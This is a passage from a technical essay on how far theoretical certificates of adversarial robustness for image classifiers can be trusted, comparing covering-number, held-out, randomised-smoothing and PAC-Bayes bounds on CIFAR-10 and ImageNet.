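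The condition $rn>m\ln255$ then requires a radius of about 5.5. A distribution within that KL radius can put $1-e^{-5.5}$, or 99.6%, of its mass on the worst possible example, so the certificate is at least 99.6% of the largest possible loss, however well the network performs. Collecting more photographs does not help as long as each new one needs its own ball.

A larger $\sigma$ does not make the bound useful either. It reduces the number of balls, but it also strengthens the adversary during training. At $\sigma=0.5$ the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common classes any classifier is wrong at least 90% of the time. Even then, a 26-dimensional cube needs 67 million balls, far above the limit of about 1,800.

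The HR certificate has the same form, but its $\delta$ is the extra budget itself. At $\delta=8/255$ the limit is 1,031 balls, and covering the 26-dimensional cube takes about $10^{31}$. This is eight orders of magnitude better than SR-WDRO but still far above the limit.

### The price of fixed labels

These figures leave out the penalty $M$ that stops the SR-WDRO adversary from changing labels. Including it shrinks $\delta$ to $\sigma/(M+2)$, which is about 1/32,000 at $M=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=8/255$. The limit then falls to 425 balls, while the 26-dimensional cube takes $10^{109}$ balls.

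A small $M$ has its own drawback, because it lets the adversary change more labels. An adversary that uses its whole average budget of 8/255 on labels can change a share $(8/255)/M$ of them. Keeping that share near 1% requires $M=3$, which already raises the covering number from $10^{39}$ to $10^{49}$. This affects the theorem but not training, because the training algorithm changes only pixels.

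### Where the theorem and the training loop part

Suppose someone found a much better covering argument. The number that a training run reports would still not be a certificate. PGD, the minibatch weights and the use of the batch maximum all tend to make it too low, and the settings do not match the theorem either:

| The theorem assumes | The training run uses | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training budget larger than the attacker's | Equal budgets in the main experiments | No certificate at the tested budget |
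| For HR, a poisoning limit of at least $\delta$ | A limit of zero in the overfitting experiments | The theorem as stated does not apply |
| A radius large enough to outweigh the covering number | A radius chosen for accuracy | Unknown or negative confidence |

In SR-WDRO, the soft attack budget adds an error that could be positive or negative, because the average movement in any batch may be above or below $\varepsilon$.

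Replacing the highest possible loss with the highest loss in the batch is most harmful when robust overfitting is worst. Once a network has memorised its attacked training images, every loss in a batch is close to zero, so the KL ball adds almost nothing. The exact formula would add 9.5% of the largest possible loss at $r=0.1$, which is still far too little to account for a robust test error such as the 51.4% of Rice and colleagues' final CIFAR-10 network. The theorem does not rule out this shortfall, because its confidence level at that radius is negative.

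In their comparison of methods, Bennouna and colleagues chose the radius by setting aside 30% of the training images for validation and trying 64 combinations of the three HR settings. Strictly, a theorem for one fixed radius does not cover a radius chosen afterwards, but adding $\ln(64)/n$ to $r$ fixes this, and at $n=50{,}000$ that is less than 0.0001. Choosing the radius by validation error is a bigger problem, because the lowest error can occur at $r=0$, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

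Liu and colleagues present one experiment as support for their second certificate, which covers an attacker weaker than the one in training. They trained at 8/255 and tested at smaller budgets. Under AutoAttack, SR-WDRO was more accurate than plain adversarial training by 2.4 points at 8/255, 1.8 at 6/255 and 0.6 at 4/255. Comparing the accuracy of two methods cannot confirm the certificate, because the certificate compares a model's SR-WDRO loss with the same model's test loss.

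They also describe the guarantee as stronger than earlier ones for Wasserstein DRO because its failure probability falls exponentially with $n$. Exponential decay is common among bounds with a fixed margin. In Hoeffding's inequality, for example, the failure probability for one fixed model and a margin $t$ is $e^{-2nt^2}$. At a real sample size, the important difference is the factor in front of the exponential, which is 1 in Hoeffding's inequality and $255^m$ here.

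### What held-out images give

The validation images in the HR experiments could have given a stronger guarantee than the theorem did. The runs on a quarter of CIFAR-10 used 30% of the data, or 3,750 images, for validation. With clean labels, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the error of every one of the 64 candidates is at most 3.1 percentage points above its validation error. This bound requires no covering number, no limit on network size and no assumption about how training works.

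For error rates measured under one fixed attack, the margins in percentage points at 95% confidence are:

| Held-out images | Either side, one model | Upper side, one model | Upper side, best of 200 checkpoints | Highest error rate after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±6.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.03% |
| 50,000 | ±0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.006% |

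The last column is the KL bound for one fixed model with no observed mistakes, which is about $3/n$.

Choosing among 200 checkpoints by test error widens the margin from 1.2 to 2.0 points at 10,000 images, because the bound has to hold for every candidate. The true increase is probably smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints behave alike. Rice and colleagues avoided it by choosing their ResNet-18 checkpoint on separate images. That checkpoint has a robust test error of 46.9%, with an upper bound of 48.1%. The checkpoint with the lowest test error, 46.7%, has a higher upper bound of 48.7% because it was chosen on the test images.

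The margin for several candidates is valid only if the list of candidates does not depend on the test images. Researchers have compared methods on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, and they base new designs on earlier ones that scored well. Nobody can list all the candidates this process involves, so even the 2.0-point margin is a guess for leaderboard models. Testing those models on new images would restore the guarantee.

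Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss, so applying it to cross-entropy requires a lower limit on the probability the network gives the correct class. If that limit is one in a million, the loss lies between 0 and 13.8, and the one-sided margin with 10,000 images is 0.17. This margin is wide for a loss of around 1 or 2, but still informative.

The network cannot train on held-out images. Setting aside 1,000 images makes little difference for CIFAR-10, but it would halve the training set in a medical dataset of 2,000 scans. A certificate that used every scan for both training and evaluation would be useful there.

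### Attacks bound the error from below and verifiers from above

All these margins apply to the error under a particular attack. An attack such as PGD can miss damaging perturbations, so that error is only a lower bound on adversarial error, however many test images are used.

Bennouna and colleagues used PGD to estimate both the HR training loss and the test loss, so their finding that the test loss is lower does not confirm the bound. A stronger attack might raise the test loss further. A test loss above the training loss would have shown that the bound failed. Similarly, Chu notes that gradient-based estimates of the Wasserstein DRO loss hold only for very small budgets and are not true upper bounds. Such estimates fail completely for an error rate, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

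A verifier tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, and an image counts as robust only if the proof succeeds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) describes exact and conservative verifiers. Exact verifiers always find an adversarial example if one exists, but they scale poorly to large networks. Conservative verifiers solve a simpler, relaxed problem and tend to reject images that are actually robust.

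Suppose PGD fools a network on 4,690 of 10,000 held-out images, and a verifier proves it correct and robust on 4,000. The adversarial error on those 10,000 images is then between 46.9% and 60%. Hoeffding's inequality widens this range to between 45.5% and 61.4% for the population error, with 95% confidence. Most of the range comes from the 1,310 images that neither method decides. More test images would narrow the Hoeffding margins but leave the undecided share about the same.

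Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty by changing the classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls minimising the expected worst-case error computationally intractable for modern networks, and presents smoothing as a method that works on any classifier. It goes as follows:

1. Add normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value and record the network's prediction.
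2. Repeat this many times and predict the most frequent class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit $p$ on the probability of that class under noise.
4. If $p$ exceeds one half, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the smoothed prediction.

With $s=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified radius is 0.64. The number of noise draws also limits the radius. If all 10,000 draws agree and the confidence limit is allowed to fail with probability 0.001, $p$ is 0.9993 and the radius is 1.60. The usual CIFAR-10 attack can reach a length of 1.74, so the radius at this noise level would not cover it even when all the draws agree.

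Smoothed classifiers also need sampling margins. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses those numbers of draws and that failure probability, and evaluates certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images. If the images are a random sample of the population, the true certified accuracy could be up to 3.9 points lower than measured on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 points lower on ImageNet, at 95% confidence. A difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better, unless they are tested on the same images and compared image by image.

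### PAC-Bayes certificates below 100%

Mustafa and colleagues combined smoothing with PAC-Bayes to get a certificate from the training data alone. They report the first non-vacuous bounds (below 100%) on adversarial error for neural networks, for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under Euclidean attacks. The certified classifier draws its weights at random from a distribution $Q$ learned in training, and the bound is on the average adversarial error over those draws.

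The argument has two parts. First, they count a training example as an error unless the smoothed network gets it right and smoothing certifies it at the attacker's radius. This count is at least the adversarial error, so here a verifier does the job that PGD does in HR training. Then they apply a PAC-Bayes theorem. Let $\hat q$ be the average share of such errors and $\pi$ a distribution over weights that does not depend on the training data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once, the adversarial error in the population is at most the largest $q$ that satisfies

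$$\hat q\log\frac{\hat q}{q}+(1-\hat q)\log\frac{1-\hat q}{1-q}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the one that gave the worst-case error rate over a KL ball, and the right side is its radius. HR training and SR-WDRO leave the radius as a setting. Here it follows from how much training has changed the distribution of weights. With $n=50{,}000$, 95% confidence and $\hat q=30\%$:

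| $\mathrm{KL}(Q,\pi)$ | Radius | Bound on adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 90% |

A radius of 0.1 is therefore conceivable for a trained network, but hard to justify. Suppose $\pi$ and $Q$ add the same normal noise to every weight, centred on the initial and trained values respectively. A divergence of 5,000 then allows training to move the weight vector by 100 times the noise's standard deviation. Spread over the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, that is a typical change per weight of 3% of the standard deviation. The network has to keep working under noise about 30 times larger than the typical change training made to each weight.

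This bound has the inverse of the noise level in place of the huge product of spectral norms in Xiao and colleagues' norm-based bound. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that averaging over random weights smooths the adversarial error, and that this may be the main reason the bounds are smaller.

But random weights also help the attacker. For a linear classifier, they prove that noise in the weights raises the expected adversarial loss. For example, adding noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each weight of a length-1 vector in 3,072 dimensions increases its length to about 2.9, so a Euclidean attack does nearly three times the damage. They add noise to the inputs partly to counter this, because input noise limits how sharply the classifier can respond to any change in the input, whatever the weights are.

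The certificate takes a lot of computation. Testing one draw of the weights on 50,000 training images with 10,000 noisy copies of each takes 500 million predictions, and the average over $Q$ requires several draws. Estimating these averages by sampling also adds two more ways for the bound to fail, and their probabilities must be counted within the 5% allowed for failure.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) also uses training data to derive PAC-Bayes certificates for test performance under attack. Its models are much simpler, so its results have little bearing on deep networks.

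For ordinary error, where PAC-Bayes has had longer to develop, a held-out set still does better. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best bounds for networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a split between training and test data. It adds that on CIFAR-10 the method becomes equivalent to a more complicated version of such a split. The bound loosens as the trained network moves away from $\pi$, and a large network ends up far from any $\pi$ chosen without seeing the data. Researchers therefore train $\pi$ on part of the data and evaluate the bound on the rest. This gives up the method's main attraction, which was using every image both to train the network and to compute the bound.

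### Non-vacuous bounds on an easier quantity

Some bounds are non-vacuous because they concern a weaker adversary. In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Viallard, Vidot and colleagues bound two averaged risks for majority votes. One is the probability of a mistake under a single random perturbation, and the other is the probability that at least one of $k$ random perturbations causes a mistake. They prove that the second risk gets closer to the true adversarial error as $k$ grows, but that neither risk exceeds it, so an upper bound on either risk may be lower than the adversarial error.

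The error under random perturbations can be far lower than the true adversarial error. Suppose that for every image one perturbation in a thousand fools the classifier. A single random perturbation succeeds 0.1% of the time and at least one of a hundred succeeds 9.5% of the time, while an attacker who searches properly always succeeds. Viallard and colleagues also prove that the true adversarial error exceeds the single-draw risk by at most the total variation distance between the randomly perturbed examples and the adversarial ones. Mustafa and colleagues object that this distance is very hard to estimate in practice, so the correction can rarely be computed.

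For some uses, the averaged risk is the right quantity. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth give the example of medical images with random noise from the scanner. A network that withstands every perturbation on 80% of images, but often fails under ordinary noise on the other 20%, could misdiagnose many patients. Wang et al. would prefer a network that is right under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could fool it more often. They say their measure does not replace adversarial risk.

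### A valid bound and a low loss

A certificate of 52% is an upper bound on the true adversarial error, which could be 51% or 5%. A model with a lower certificate than another does not necessarily have a lower error, because the other model's bound may be looser.

A small gap between training and test adversarial loss does not show that adversarial error is low. If a classifier always answers "cat", no attack can change its answer. On ten equally common classes, its adversarial error is 90% in the population and close to 90% in any large training set. The gap is nearly zero and a tight certificate is easy to compute, even though the model is useless. A low upper bound on adversarial error is better evidence if it rests on a verifier and a sample the model has not seen, or on a PAC-Bayes bound with a small radius. High accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack is weaker evidence because it depends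 on the belief that no much better attack exists, and no theorem assigns a probability to that belief.

### What an average over P leaves out

Even a tight and valid certificate applies only to an average over inputs drawn from $P$. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to other changes of distribution, such as a move to a new domain, but only if every test example lies within $\varepsilon$ of a draw from $P$ and keeps its label. Brightening every photograph by 9 steps on the 0–255 scale, as a different camera might, exceeds a budget of 8/255. Rotating a picture by a few degrees also exceeds it, because many pixel values near edges change by far more. A certificate for such shifts and attacks requires data from the new source or a perturbation set that includes them.

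The average also hides differences between classes. An adversarial error of 10% over ten equally common classes could mean that the network fails on one class every time. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on the error of the worst class for this reason. Held-out images can also be used to bound that error, but less tightly. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an upper bound that holds for all ten classes at once has a margin of 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the average error.

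An attacker who chooses which inputs to send is a more serious problem. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the attacker may move an image, but the theorems assume that the images are drawn at random. Suppose a network has made no mistakes on 10,000 attacked images, so that its error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the rate is just under that limit, an attacker who tries another 10,000 random images has a 95% chance of finding one on which the network fails. The attacker can then send that image every time, which makes the network's error rate against this attacker 100%, even though the 0.03% bound still holds for randomly drawn images.

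Smoothing can prove that the prediction for a particular photograph will not change within a radius of 0.64, but it can't prove that the prediction is right, because a new photograph has no label. The bound on the population gives a rate of correct answers but does not identify which photographs the network gets wrong.
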